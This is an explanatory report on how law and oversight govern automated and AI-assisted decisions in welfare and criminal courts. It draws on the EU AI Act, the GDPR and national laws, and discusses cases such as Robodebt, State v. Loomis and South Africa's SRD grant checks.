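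Effective oversight needs one named owner with the power to stop the system and a manual process to return to. DWP's record lists the head of its Integrated Risk and Intelligence Service as the owner of the advances model, whereas HMRC's Child Benefit checks had no single responsible official. It also helps to agree in advance on a figure that triggers a pause. A rule to pause the Child Benefit checks if fewer than half of the people under enquiry proved ineligible would have halted the full scheme, but only once enough cases had closed to show the rate. DWP says it retrains its model after a "significant" fall in performance or when it finds disparities, but it does not specify in its record how large either has to be.

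Claimants can spot errors that officials miss. If software confuses two people with similar names, each will know at once which record is not theirs. Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban therefore want recipients to sit on oversight bodies, with formal powers to obtain information from agencies and their contractors. They note that a standard 30-day comment period may be too short for a system that took years to build.

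Outside scrutiny has already made some facts about DWP's models public. UKAuthority's *NAO raises questions over DWP use of machine learning* reports that DWP was running a fairness analysis every week. Parliament's Public Accounts Committee still concluded that DWP "has not yet done enough to understand the impact of machine learning". In response, DWP promised to publish its analysis of bias, according to Public Law Project's *DWP needs to assess bias in its automated systems says committee*. The February 2024 assessment had become public only through a freedom of information request. Big Brother Watch reports that DWP also went to court to keep details of the model's data risks secret.

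DWP has since let one outside body examine classified information. The Independent Monitoring Authority (IMA, 2026), which monitors the post-Brexit rights of EU citizens in Britain, visited DWP and was satisfied that the model does not use nationality or anything similar as a risk factor, and that safeguards were in place. This is better evidence than DWP's own word, but nobody else can check it. The model also refers non-UK nationals at a higher rate, which shows that leaving out nationality does not ensure equal treatment. DWP could let an auditor decide a random sample of the model's referrals again and publish the error rate for each group, which would reveal little that a fraudster could use.

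## What does the law require of the agency or court?

An agency can drop voluntary oversight when money runs short, so claimants and defendants depend on the safeguards the law requires. As of December 2026, the main duties in the European Union's AI Act, the most detailed statute on the subject, do not yet apply to welfare offices and courts. Most of the required safeguards come from older laws on data protection, benefits and public administration.

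### The European Union's AI Act

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, covers software that infers from its inputs how to produce predictions, recommendations or decisions. Its preamble leaves out systems that only carry out rules written by people. Robodebt's averaging would therefore probably fall outside the Act, and so might a simple comparison of two databases. Other laws might still stop an agency from repeating Robodebt's mistake.

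The strictest duties apply to "high-risk" uses, which include these from the Act's Annex III:

| Field | Uses classed as high-risk |
|---|---|
| Welfare | Assessing whether people qualify for essential public benefits, and granting, reducing, revoking or reclaiming those benefits |
| Law enforcement | Estimating the risk that someone will offend or reoffend, assessing the reliability of evidence, and profiling people during an investigation |
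| Courts | Helping a judge to research and interpret facts and law, or to apply the law to the facts |

Amsterdam's Smart Check is harder to classify because it chose applications for investigation and did not decide who qualified. The city could have argued that this is not an assessment of eligibility, and an applicant could have replied that the purpose of the investigation was to settle her eligibility. The European Commission has issued draft guidelines on which systems count as high-risk, according to Paul, Weiss' *Next stop on the Digital Omnibus*. The Act exempts listed systems that perform only a narrow procedural or preparatory task, unless they profile people. Calculating a fraud score from personal data normally counts as profiling.

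Article 14 requires the developer of a high-risk system to design it so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, interpret its output, stay aware of automation bias, disregard or reverse a result, and stop the system.

Article 26 requires the agency using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The agency must also monitor the system, suspend its use if it becomes dangerous, and keep any logs it controls for at least six months. An agency that relied on temporary staff who could not judge payroll records, as HMRC did, would struggle to meet the oversight requirement.

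Under Article 27, a public body must assess the effect on people's fundamental rights before it first uses most high-risk systems. The assessment must describe how and how often the body will use the system, whom it will affect, what harm it could do, how people will oversee it, and what the body will do if harm occurs. The body must send the results to a national regulator. This requirement is weaker than Green's proposal because the body does not have to prove that its oversight works.

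#### Which parts are in force

None of these three articles applies yet. They were due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus on AI postponed them. This package of amendments entered into force six days before that date, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) gives 2 December 2027 as the new date for the uses in Annex III, which include all the welfare, police and court uses above. The postponement covers sections 1 to 3 of the Act's third chapter, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, and Articles 14, 26 and 27 are all in those sections. For AI in regulated products, the new date is in August 2028.

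Public authorities may have longer to bring high-risk systems they already use into compliance. The Act as adopted in 2024 gave them until August 2030, unless they significantly changed a system's design before then.

The bans in Article 5 of the EU AI Act have applied since February 2025. One forbids predicting, based solely on profiling or personality traits, that a person will commit a crime. It does not cover tools that support a human assessment already based on verifiable facts about a crime. A reoffending score that counts convictions and that a judge weighs with other evidence is more likely to be high-risk than banned, but the word "solely" leaves room for dispute.

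Another ban concerns social scoring, which means rating people over time by their behaviour or personal characteristics. It applies if the rating leads to disproportionate treatment, or to bad treatment in an unrelated part of life. The ban would clearly cover a benefits agency that stopped payments to people with low scores for neighbourly behaviour. The Omnibus adds two bans from 2 December 2026, but AKOS's *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence* explains that these concern sexual images made without consent and child sexual abuse material.

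### When a score is itself a decision

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has applied since 2018, and it covers systems that follow fixed rules as well as those that use machine learning. Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects. It makes exceptions for contracts, explicit consent and decisions that national law authorises with suitable safeguards, and welfare agencies mostly need the last of these.

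An agency might try to avoid Article 22 by having an official sign whatever the software recommends. The EU Court of Justice's SCHUFA judgment of December 2023 (C-634/21) made this harder. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, had calculated a score for a woman, and a bank then refused her a loan. SCHUFA argued that it had only produced a number and that the bank had made the decision.

The court ruled that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score led to refusal almost every time. SCHUFA had argued that the bank made the decision. On that view, SCHUFA would not have owed the applicant the explanation that the law requires for automated decisions, even though it could have explained the score and the bank could not.

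The judgment does not set a percentage at which reliance becomes strong. Frequent agreement with a score does not prove reliance on it. To show that its staff do not draw strongly on a score, an agency would therefore need to compare cases decided with and without it, as in Dane County.

SCHUFA concerned a private contract, so applying it to benefits is an argument by analogy. The analogy is good because Article 22 also covers public bodies. A separate EU directive forbids police, prosecutors and criminal courts from making solely automated decisions that harm someone, unless a law authorises those decisions and provides at least a right to human intervention.

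### Britain: automation allowed, with safeguards

Britain kept the GDPR when it left the EU, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 has replaced Article 22. Public bodies may now generally let software make significant decisions alone if they provide certain safeguards. *The Machine Recommends, the Official Signs* (Huq, 2026) lists these as information about the decision, a chance to respond, human intervention and a way to contest the result. The safeguards have applied since 5 February 2026.

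Stricter limits remain for sensitive data, including health data. According to Inside Privacy's *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision making guidance*, solely automated decisions that use such data are generally prohibited unless the person explicitly consents, or there is a substantial public interest and a further condition applies. An agency that wanted software alone to decide disability claims would have to meet this test.

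A decision is solely automated under the Act if no person has meaningful involvement in taking it. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the data protection regulator, has proposed a test for this in draft guidance. As the law firm Stevens & Bolton summarises it, the person must have real authority, understand the basis of the output and be able to challenge or override it. Designing the software does not count as involvement, because the designer acts before there is any case to decide. Under this test, a worker who suspends a family's payments after seeing only that no return flight was recorded might not be meaningfully involved.

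Shoosmiths' *Humans in the lead* (2026), a report for London's councils, points out that human review determines whether a decision counts as solely automated and is also one of the safeguards an agency must offer for decisions that are. A claimant refused by software alone therefore has a statutory right to human intervention, but one whose file an official read quickly may not, if that reading was meaningful. The privacy group EPIC objects that the ICO's guidance deals with an "extremely narrow area" of automated decision-making.

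The new safeguards may not cover much of DWP's use of its advances model. An official decides every refusal without seeing the model's score, so the refusals probably fall outside the safeguards. The model's selection of people to check would be covered only if a check counts as a significant decision. That is hard to argue if the check delays an advance by one day, and easier if it delays it by several weeks.

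In *Tameside*, an older case about grammar schools, the House of Lords held that a minister must ask himself the right question and take reasonable steps to get the information needed to answer it. Huq argues that an authority relying heavily on an AI recommendation must therefore inquire into the system's suitability and reliability, as well as the facts of the case. An official who did not know whether half of the system's flags were correct or only one in eight would struggle to show that they had met this duty.

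But judges intervene only if no reasonable authority could have thought that it had enough information. Paul Craig, a scholar of administrative law, questions whether that standard is strict enough for AI. Huq thinks it is, because an authority that relies on a system cannot make a rational decision without information about it.

### The United States: rules for each programme

In April 2025, the White House budget office issued memorandum M-25-21, which replaced earlier instructions to US federal agencies on AI. It classes AI as "high-impact" if its output is a principal basis for a decision with legal or similarly significant effects. Agencies must test such a system before use, assess its impact, monitor it, train the people who operate it, provide human oversight and offer a way to appeal. They had a year to comply or stop using the system.

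Each agency decides which of its systems are high-impact, and its chief AI officer can waive a requirement in writing. The memorandum does not bind courts or states, although states run SNAP, Medicaid and unemployment insurance. It might apply to the companies that review Medicare claims under WISeR, but it does not apply to Michigan's case reader or Nevada's draft rulings.

State agencies must follow the rules of each benefit programme. Under federal law, the staff who certify households for SNAP must be public employees hired on merit, and Medicaid and unemployment insurance have similar rules. Congress wrote these rules with patronage in mind, long before anyone proposed using software to read case files, which helps explain why Ho and colleagues found them unclear about automation. Federal regulations on Medicaid renewals, by contrast, favour automation, because they require states to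 renew coverage from reliable data they already hold, where they can, before asking the person for anything.

The Computer Matching and Privacy Protection Act of 1988 offers the best protection against a false match. Under the Act, an agency that finds a discrepancy in a match with federal records generally may not cut or stop a benefit until it has independently verified the information. For income, it must confirm the amount, whether the person could use it, and when she had it. An agency that followed this rule could not have charged Nadia A$5,525, because an annual total does not show in which fortnights she earned the money. However, the rule does not cover a state's comparisons of its own files, and an agency's data board can waive verification for some highly reliable records.

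Criminal courts have fewer rules. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), Wisconsin's Supreme Court allowed judges to consider a COMPAS score at sentencing but not to make it the deciding factor. Under Louisiana's parole law, by contrast, a score alone can rule out release. California requires any court that permits generative AI to adopt a policy on its use, but this rule covers judges only when they are not deciding cases. When they are, a non-binding standard applies.

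The federal government and the states also disagree about who should regulate AI. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and asked officials to draft a national law that would override many of them. The executive order can't repeal state laws by itself, and it excludes states' rules for their own purchase and use of AI from the proposed override. A state law about private lenders is therefore at greater risk in this dispute than one that requires the state's caseworkers to verify a flag.

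### Australia after Robodebt

The Robodebt debts were unlawful because averaging did not establish what people had earned, even if officials had worked out every average by hand. Using a computer to raise the debts did not in itself make them unlawful. Section 6A of Australia's Social Security (Administration) Act 1999, quoted in HWL Ebsworth's *Automated decision making and administrative law* (2021), lets the head of the department use computer programs for any purpose for which he or she may make decisions. Services Australia, the agency that pays benefits, still lists the section in its staff manual.

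The Royal Commission recommended better legal governance of automated decisions in 2023. Three years later, the government gave the Attorney-General the task of developing a framework for federal agencies, according to iTnews' *Feds move to regulate automated decision-making*. One of two bills that took different approaches at the time would let computers make "evaluative" decisions, which involve judgement or discretion, in the disability insurance scheme. Ed Santow, a former Human Rights Commissioner, said this bill would make automated decisions harder to review.

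The other bill concerns a tool that has set funding levels for aged care since November 2025. Human assessors collect the data but cannot override the result, and the tool has put some people whose health had worsened in a lower funding class. When iTnews reported on the bill, the department had received 834 requests for internal review. The Senate had voted to let assessors override the tool, but the lower house had not yet passed the change.

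From 10 December 2026, Australian agencies and companies must describe their automated decisions in their privacy policies. Mondaq's *Decisions In The Dark No More* explains that this duty applies if a program uses personal information to make a decision that could significantly affect someone, or to do something "substantially and directly related" to making it. The duty is therefore wider than Britain's safeguards and could cover a risk score that an official reads. But it is also much less demanding, because an agency can comply by naming the kinds of decisions and data involved.

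### New Zealand's new power to automate

New Zealand's welfare law used to allow automation only for listed matters. The New Zealand Government's *Social Security (Modernisation) Amendment Bill* repealed the list, so the Ministry of Social Development (MSD) can now approve a system to make "any decision" under the legislation it administers. Parliament passed the Bill under urgency at the end of May 2026, without select committee hearings. It received assent on 4 June, according to the New Zealand Parliament's *Social Security (Modernisation) Amendment Bill* (2026), and the wider power has applied since 1 July.

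MSD first used it for benefits paid to people raising children whose parents have died or cannot care for them. The software continues the benefit if the carer confirms online that nothing has changed and suspends it if the carer does not reply by the deadline, according to the New Zealand Gazette's *Notice Under the Social Security Act 2018* (July 2026). MSD normally has to give 20 working days' warning. If there is still no reply after eight weeks, it cancels most benefits. Like the agencies in Michigan and Britain, MSD treats a failure to reply as grounds to stop a payment, but here it does not accuse the carer of anything.

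#### The arguments

Louise Upston, the minister responsible for New Zealand's Ministry of Social Development (MSD), says it makes millions of decisions a year, many of them simple. In the New Zealand Government's *Improving welfare system efficiency* (2026), she says that automation will reduce errors and unnecessary debt and give case managers more time to help people find work. She adds that software will handle only straightforward decisions that need no discretion.

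New Zealand's Ministry of Social Development (MSD) told the broadcaster RNZ that the changes would not involve generative AI, according to 1News' *Govt lauds new law allowing AI to make benefit decisions* (2026). The Bill's power has no such limit, and the definition of automation in MSD's own Automated Decision-Making Standard includes patterns found by machine learning. The standard requires officials to identify the legal risks, and then remove, reduce or accept them, before they automate a discretionary decision.

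The Green Party's *Government clears the way to automate decisions about people’s survival* (2026) cites Robodebt and argues that a computer can't judge whether the rules fit a family's situation. CCS Disability Action's *A machine should never decide if a disabled person survives* (2026) adds that a system designed to save money will tend to refuse people. MSD's figures only partly support this. In its disclosure statement on the Bill, MSD expects a larger package to save a net NZ$158 million over five years. About NZ$20.5 million of that comes from this Bill, all of it through a new rule that removes a child from a carer's benefit at 18 unless the carer shows the child is still studying and financially dependent. Most of those children may no longer qualify, but some of the savings could come from carers who are entitled to the money and miss the letter.

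MSD must consult the Privacy Commissioner and the Human Rights Commission before changing its standard, but neither can veto a change. The standard must cover seven topics, including bias and human oversight, though MSD's chief executive can approve exceptions. CCS also complains that MSD can rewrite the standard whenever it likes, which is slightly overstated given these requirements. The Privacy Commissioner's office supported the safeguards but remained concerned about the breadth of the power.

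A failure in August gave both sides some support. MSD had wrongly suspended payments after a backlog of paperwork from an earlier law on benefit reviews, according to the Public Service Association's *Rushed law changes, and automated decision-making on top of job cuts* (2026). The union blames job cuts and expects automation to multiply such mistakes. It also says that staff processed that change manually, which fits the minister's complaint about manual work. Automation could make a backlog more harmful. If a carer's reply is still unopened at the deadline, software that suspends payments then will treat her as someone who never answered.

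### Who must check, and when

The laws differ most in when they require a person to be involved. The AI Act will require someone who can intervene while a high-risk system is in use, whereas New Zealand mostly requires a person only after a claimant challenges the result. If the oversight works, the AI Act will protect a claimant who loses her payment by mistake before she notices anything, while in New Zealand she usually has to notice the mistake and challenge it herself.

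The agency often judges its own compliance, and none of the rules below sets a minimum share of wrong flags that reviewers must catch.

| Rule | Is a person required? | When? | With what power? | Who checks? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, from December 2027 | Yes, for high-risk systems | While the system is in use | To disregard or reverse a result, or stop the system | National regulators |
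| EU GDPR, Article 22 | Yes, unless an exception applies | Before the decision takes effect | To influence the outcome in a real way | Data protection authorities and courts |
| UK Act of 2025 | Not usually, except for some uses of sensitive data | On request, after the decision | To intervene in the decision | The ICO and courts |
| US memorandum M-25-21 | Yes, for high-impact federal AI | During use | To intervene | The agency itself, which reports to the budget office |
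| US SNAP rules | Yes, a public employee hired on merit | When the state certifies a household | To decide eligibility | USDA |
| Australian social security law | No general requirement | On review or appeal | To change the decision | Reviewers, tribunals and the Ombudsman |
| New Zealand's Act and standard | Only if MSD cannot adequately reduce bias or fix a fault | Otherwise, after a challenge | To correct the decision and look beyond the automated part | Mainly MSD itself |

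## How can a person challenge a decision shaped by a score?

The person affected often has to find the mistake herself, whatever duties the law puts on the agency, and she may be without welfare payments while she does. She needs to learn that software was involved, get reasons she can respond to, check the data and reach someone who can change the result.

### Finding out that software was involved

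*Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission* (Carney, 2026) reports that Australians who won Robodebt cases at a tribunal knew by February 2017 that the agency was using a crude form of automation. But the details stayed secret, even from the legal aid solicitors and the experienced barrister who challenged the scheme in the Federal Court. The Royal Commission recommended ending the automatic secrecy of cabinet documents, but the government refused. The workings of a future scheme could therefore also stay secret if they appear only in cabinet papers.

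New provisions for Australia's disability insurance scheme are meant to ensure that each decision notice states whether a computer program made the decision. Carney finds this promising, but only if the notice arrives early enough and contains enough information for the person to decide what to do next.

Public registers would help lawyers and journalists more than individual claimants. *Getting people involved in welfare automation*, from the eight-country European research project AUTO-WELF, proposes a European register of welfare systems. The register would include simple rule-based software that the AI Act does not cover, as well as systems that caseworkers operate. This wide scope is sensible, since simple arithmetic caused Robodebt, but a claimant would still need an individual notice to learn whether a listed system had handled her case.

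Carney argues that people should not have an individual right to appeal against being selected for a fraud check. He thinks selection by an algorithm does no more harm than selection by a human investigator, and that a regulator should look for bias in the selection. This argument works if payments continue during the check, but it is much less convincing where selection itself stops them, as it did when HMRC suspended Child Benefit on the day it opened an enquiry.

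### Reasons specific enough to dispute

In 2006 Indiana gave IBM a ten-year contract, worth more than $1 billion, to modernise how the state decided claims for food stamps, Medicaid and cash welfare. Call centres and document-scanning centres took over much of the work of local caseworkers. The system followed fixed steps and did not score anyone. The state could refuse an applicant for "failure to cooperate" if she missed a telephone interview or if staff could not match her faxed payslip to her file.

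If she had sent 20 pages and the centre had lost one, she could not have known from that phrase which page to send again. She might have concluded that she earned too much and given up.

Indiana cancelled the contract in 2009. In *Perdue v. Gargano* (2012), the state's Supreme Court ruled that the refusal notices breached due process because they explained too little. The court still allowed the state to refuse food stamps to people who failed to cooperate, for example by not providing a document. But the state has to explain a refusal well enough for the person to respond.

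### Seeing the data and the calculation

Arkansas and Idaho used algorithms to decide how much help disabled people received at home. In Arkansas, nurses had set the weekly hours of care using their own judgment. From 2016 they entered answers to a long questionnaire, and software sorted each person into a group with a fixed number of hours. Thousands of residents lost hours, according to Axios. One of them, Tammy Dobbs, who has cerebral palsy, went from 56 hours a week to 32.

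The nurses knew the questionnaire answers and the resulting hours but not the rules that connected them, and for a long time nobody else on the state's staff could explain those rules. De Liban, who sued the state, told Axios that the algorithm worked in "patently absurd ways". He has described an assessor who recorded that an amputee had no foot problems, which the patient could have disputed if he had seen the answer. But the lawsuit also exposed a coding error that gave many people with cerebral palsy too few hours, and patients could not have found that error by checking their own questionnaires.

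In 2018 an Arkansas court barred the state from using the algorithm because the state had not given the public proper notice of the change. The court therefore did not have to decide whether the algorithm's results were right.

Idaho used a formula to set a yearly care budget for each adult with a developmental disability. After many budgets fell in 2011, the state refused to disclose the formula, calling it a trade secret. The American Civil Liberties Union sued and obtained it. The state had discarded much of its past data as unreliable and built the formula on the rest. In *K.W. v. Armstrong* (2016), a federal court ruled that the budgets were arbitrary and violated due process, and it ordered the state to fix the method and the appeals procedure. Under a later settlement, Idaho agreed to develop a replacement.

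Gilman (2026) argues in *Code and Consequences* that hearings are "essentially useless" while a system stays closed. That fits the Arkansas and Idaho cases, where a patient could describe her needs but could not show where the formula had gone wrong. The claim is too strong for a debt like Nadia's in the Robodebt example, because her payslips disprove the average even if nobody explains the software.

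#### State v. Loomis

A person cannot disprove a prediction with a document such as a payslip. Eric Loomis pleaded guilty in Wisconsin to fleeing a police officer and driving a car without the owner's consent. His pre-sentence report included COMPAS scores that rated him high risk, and the judge mentioned them when sentencing him to six years in prison. Loomis could see the scores and most of the facts behind them, but the company that developed COMPAS kept secret how it weighted those facts. He argued that he could not test whether the scores were accurate and that they described groups of people, not him.

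In *State v. Loomis* (2016), Wisconsin's Supreme Court rejected Eric Loomis's challenge to the use of risk scores at his sentencing, and the US Supreme Court declined to hear the case. The Wisconsin court reasoned that Loomis could correct the facts behind the scores, since they came from his own answers and public records. It also accepted that the judge would have imposed the same sentence without the scores. But a score can be wrong even when the facts behind it are correct, for example if the software mistakenly counts every earlier arrest twice.

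The court did require written warnings in any report that contains COMPAS scores. They tell the judge that:

- the company does not disclose how it weighs the factors or calculates the score
- the scores rest on group data and cannot identify a particular high-risk individual
- some studies have questioned whether the tool rates minority offenders too high
- the tool uses a national comparison group, and nobody had completed a validation study for Wisconsin
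- the developer did not design it for sentencing

A *Harvard Law Review* comment (2017) argued that the warnings would do little to make judges more sceptical, because they do not indicate how serious the problems are and judges cannot assess the tool themselves. That criticism is right, because a judge who reads that studies have "raised questions" cannot tell whether to discount a score slightly or ignore it. She would learn more from the share of Wisconsin defendants with the same score who reoffended. Shirley Abrahamson, one of the judges who decided the case, wrote that the court's lack of understanding of COMPAS had been a significant problem.

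#### The European right to an explanation

In February 2025, the EU Court of Justice treated trade secrets differently in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22). A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month after an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet. The customer asked for "meaningful information about the logic involved", which the GDPR entitles people to receive about automated decisions.

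The court ruled that the credit company had to explain, in terms the customer could understand, the procedure and principles it had actually applied to her data. A complex formula would not be enough, but the company could instead tell her how far different data would have changed the result. If the company claims a trade secret, it must show the disputed information to a regulator or court, which then weighs the company's interests against hers.

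A welfare claimant might learn in this way that the system would not have flagged her if it had found one registered address for her instead of three. If two of the addresses belong to somebody with a similar name, she knows what to dispute. Agencies may fairly object that fraudsters could use such explanations to avoid being flagged. The court's solution lets a regulator examine information the claimant cannot see, but she then depends on the regulator to find any errors.

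Carney would allow no exception for business secrets in welfare. He argues that if no vendor will sell a system on those terms, the government should build its own, even if that costs more.

The ruling would not have helped a defendant like Loomis in Europe, because the GDPR does not cover the prosecution and punishment of crimes. It also does not help someone if an official really made the decision. Article 86 of the AI Act should partly help in both situations. It applies when a decision based on the output of most types of high-risk AI system significantly affects someone in a way she believes harms her health, safety or fundamental rights. She can then ask the agency or court for a clear explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision, even if a person made it.

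People may have to wait until December 2027 to use Article 86, because it applies only to systems classified as high-risk and the EU has postponed the rules for those systems. The duty to explain falls on the body that uses the system, so an agency that understands its software as poorly as Arkansas did would have little to tell the person affected.

### Keeping the benefit during the appeal

In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the US Supreme Court ruled that a state must offer a hearing before it ends someone's welfare payments. New York already offered one afterwards, but the court reasoned that a person who depends on welfare may have nothing to live on while she waits, which also makes it harder to fight the decision. The state must give her notice and reasons, and let her present evidence in person and question witnesses against her. An impartial official must then decide based on the rules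 and the evidence at the hearing. A state that relies on a score ought to send someone who can explain it, because she can't question the score itself.

*Goldberg* protects people who already receive a benefit, not new applicants. The Supreme Court narrowed it in *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), which allowed the government to stop disability payments before a hearing. Courts now weigh what the person could lose, the risk of a mistake, the value of extra safeguards and the cost to the government. An agency's error rate is therefore relevant evidence. If a data match was wrong about more than half the people whose payments it stopped, as HMRC's was, that error rate would be a strong argument for holding a hearing before payments stop.

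SNAP and Medicaid recipients can generally keep their benefits during an appeal if they file it before the cut takes effect. But if they lose, the state can ask for the money back, and that risk may deter people with valid grounds from appealing.

Omega Young, an Indiana woman with cancer, missed an appointment to renew her Medicaid because she was in hospital. The state cut off her benefits for failure to cooperate. She appealed and won, but Virginia Eubanks writes in her book *Automating Inequality* that the decision came the day after Young died.

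### Reaching someone who can change the result

South Africa's Social Relief of Distress grant pays R370 a month, about $23, to around eight million people. The state's social security agency automatically checks bank accounts and government databases to find out whether an applicant's income exceeds R624 a month. According to *Institute for Economic Justice and Another v Minister of Social Development* (Twala, 2025), people had to appeal online and could not submit any evidence that they had not provided with their application.

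Suppose Thandi has no income, but her sister sends her R700 towards their mother's funeral. The bank check finds the R700, and the agency refuses her the grant. She has a letter from her sister explaining the payment, but the rules forbid her to submit it. Without it, the appeal tribunal sees the same R700 and reaches the same result, however carefully it reads the file. Thandi must also appeal separately for every month the agency refuses, and each appeal can take 60 to 90 days, according to Briefly News' *SASSA SRD Grant Declined?*.

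The Institute for Economic Justice, a think tank, and the campaign group #PayTheGrants challenged the regulations with affidavits from 79 grant applicants. They cited a 2021 research estimate that the checks wrongly rejected 4.5 million of 13 million eligible people, partly because the employment data were one to two years old. Roberts (2026) reports their more recent figures, a 33% error rate in the databases and a 99% rejection rate for appeals, which they called a "massive red flag". A tribunal that may look only at the data behind the original refusal will confirm most refusals, so the 99% rate is better evidence of how narrow the appeal is than of how many appellants qualified.

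Approvals fell from 10.9 million to 5.6 million between March and April 2022, when new regulations took effect. The automated checks were only one possible cause, because the same regulations made applications online-only and cut the income limit from R595 to R350.

The National Treasury argued that the bank check was the most reliable proof of income and that the online process protected against fraud. The social development department and its agency argued that applicants without a smartphone could borrow one. The state did not oppose a wider appeal that would allow new evidence.

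On 23 January 2025, High Court judge Twala struck down the regulations that authorised the bank and database checks, according to Mark Gaffley, a legal scholar writing on allAfrica. Twala also ordered the government to accept applications in person and to raise the grant and the income limit over time.

The government appealed. At the hearing on 25 August 2026, it warned that the High Court's order could cost up to R139 billion a year, according to GroundUp's *Judges grill Treasury on SRD grant*. The judges asked whether the government's kiosks and other help were enough for people without phones, internet access or digital skills. They reserved judgment. The social development department says it cannot finalise its plans for permanent income support until they rule, according to allAfrica's *Decision On Basic Income Support Delayed Until Court Ruling On SRD Grant*. Most of the R139 billion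 presumably comes from paying more people a larger grant. Letting Thandi submit her sister's letter would cost far less, and the government could allow it however the court rules on the rest.

### Correcting the copies

A claimant who wins her appeal may still have a false accusation on record elsewhere. Gilman writes that accusations of fraud have become permanent data points that can limit people's access to housing and jobs. In Michigan, people falsely accused of fraud through MiDAS lost out on homes and jobs because the debts had damaged their credit scores, and repaying them did not undo this harm.

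Under Article 19 of the GDPR, an organisation that corrects someone's data must notify everyone it has disclosed the data to, unless this is impossible or takes disproportionate effort. If the person asks, it must also tell them who the recipients are. An agency that has not logged who received the data cannot do either reliably.

In South Africa the mistake is often in a database that the grant agency does not run. If the unemployment insurance fund still lists a man as employed, he may win one month's appeal and fail the same check the next month. The grant applicants argued that the state could not reasonably expect them to keep its databases up to date.

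### Why individual appeals miss systematic errors

Only about one in 2,000 false Robodebt debts reached an outside tribunal, or roughly 400 of the 794,000 that Carney counts. That count is higher than the 470,000 debts the government promised to refund in 2020. Before going to the tribunal, people had to go through two internal reviews, one of which the law did not require. The department also avoided issuing the formal decision that people needed in order to appeal.

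Internal reviews are also slow compared with software. The department allows itself 49 days to complete one. At Robodebt's peak rate of 20,000 debts a week, the department could have raised another 140,000 in that time.

Claimants' successful appeals did not help anyone else. The tribunal's first tier ruled against the method in about 210 cases, and the government did not appeal any of them. First-tier hearings and reasons were private, whereas a further appeal would have led to a public hearing and a published ruling. The agency could therefore keep sending out debts calculated in the same way after losing a case.

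An impartial tribunal can also miss a cause shared by many cases when it hears them one at a time. In a single case, the Arkansas coding error would have looked like one patient with too few hours of care. To recognise it, someone had to compare many patients with the same condition or read the code.

### Remedies for everyone affected

| Remedy | Can it help people who never complained? | Can it force the agency to act? |
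|---|---|---|
| Class action | Yes, if they belong to the group | Yes, if the agency broke the law or agrees to settle |
| Ombudsman | Yes, by investigating the whole scheme | Usually not, because it makes recommendations |
| Audit | Yes, by finding errors in a sample of all cases | Usually not, without separate enforcement powers |
| Automatic reopening | Yes, and they need not apply | Only if a law or court requires it |

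A class action can win money for hundreds of thousands of people, but some Robodebt victims will wait until at least 2028 for theirs. Courts can also intervene only if the law was broken. Carney asks what would have stopped an equally inaccurate but lawful scheme, and doubts that the old safeguards would have ended it without a change of government. Similarly, Arkansas lost because it failed to give public notice, so it could in principle have given notice and adopted the same formula.

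An ombudsman can investigate without proving illegality, which makes the office better suited to a lawful but careless system. In practice, its effectiveness depends on officials being candid and the ombudsman having the courage to use the office's powers. Carney cites the Royal Commission's finding that Australia's Ombudsman had strong powers it did not use, and left doubts about Robodebt's legality out of its reports. The office did better in August 2025, when it reported that automated suspensions and cancellations of unemployment payments did not comply with the law, a problem the tribunal had neither detected nor referred. AUTO-WELF recommends a special algorithm ombudsman in each EU member state.

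Audits are the best way to measure errors among people who never appeal, because an auditor can choose cases at random. The Royal Commission wanted a public body with the power to audit automated decisions for fairness, bias and usability, but Australia had not created one when Carney wrote. He favours a proposal for a single body that would review individual cases and continually monitor the systems behind them.

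Claimants have the least to do when an agency reopens cases automatically. HMRC did a version of this when it used payroll records to restore payments without waiting for families to reply. Automatic reopening is harder after a case has closed. Robodebt files had no label showing which debts came from averaging, so when the Royal Commission wanted to count the tribunal cases, staff had to search by hand for people with suspiciously steady earnings. If an agency stores the rule and software version with each decision, it can run one search to find everyone affected by a fault.

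Since 2024, Australia's new Administrative Review Tribunal has been able to refer systemic problems to ministers, departments and a review council. The department then has three months to report what it has done. The first referral concerned a ruling on income assigned to the wrong fortnights. The department suspended recovery of the affected debts, but the council declined to open an inquiry. The law does not guarantee that a department will correct the affected cases. A stronger rule would require an agency that loses an appeal because of a software fault to check its other files for the same fault.

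### Does a right of appeal make people trust AI?

The Max Planck Institute's *Automatically disadvantaged?* (2025) describes surveys of more than 3,200 people in the United States and Britain. Respondents could choose to wait longer for a human official, for example eight weeks, or get a faster decision from an AI system with a 5% to 30% higher risk of a wrong refusal. People on benefits were more reluctant to choose AI than others. People not on benefits overestimated how much recipients would trust it, even when the researchers paid them for accurate guesses.

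In the British survey, half the participants received Universal Credit. The researchers told some participants that they could appeal to a human administrator. Trust rose a little, but people's basic view of AI in welfare hardly changed.

This is weak evidence about appeals that work well, because the right was hypothetical. A person who has been through an appeal like South Africa's would have good reason to doubt the promise of another. An appeal can also correct mistakes for people who still distrust the system, so trust is not the best test of it. But some of the distrust may have little to do with errors. Many British participants said they would prefer a human caseworker even if the AI were just as fast and accurate.
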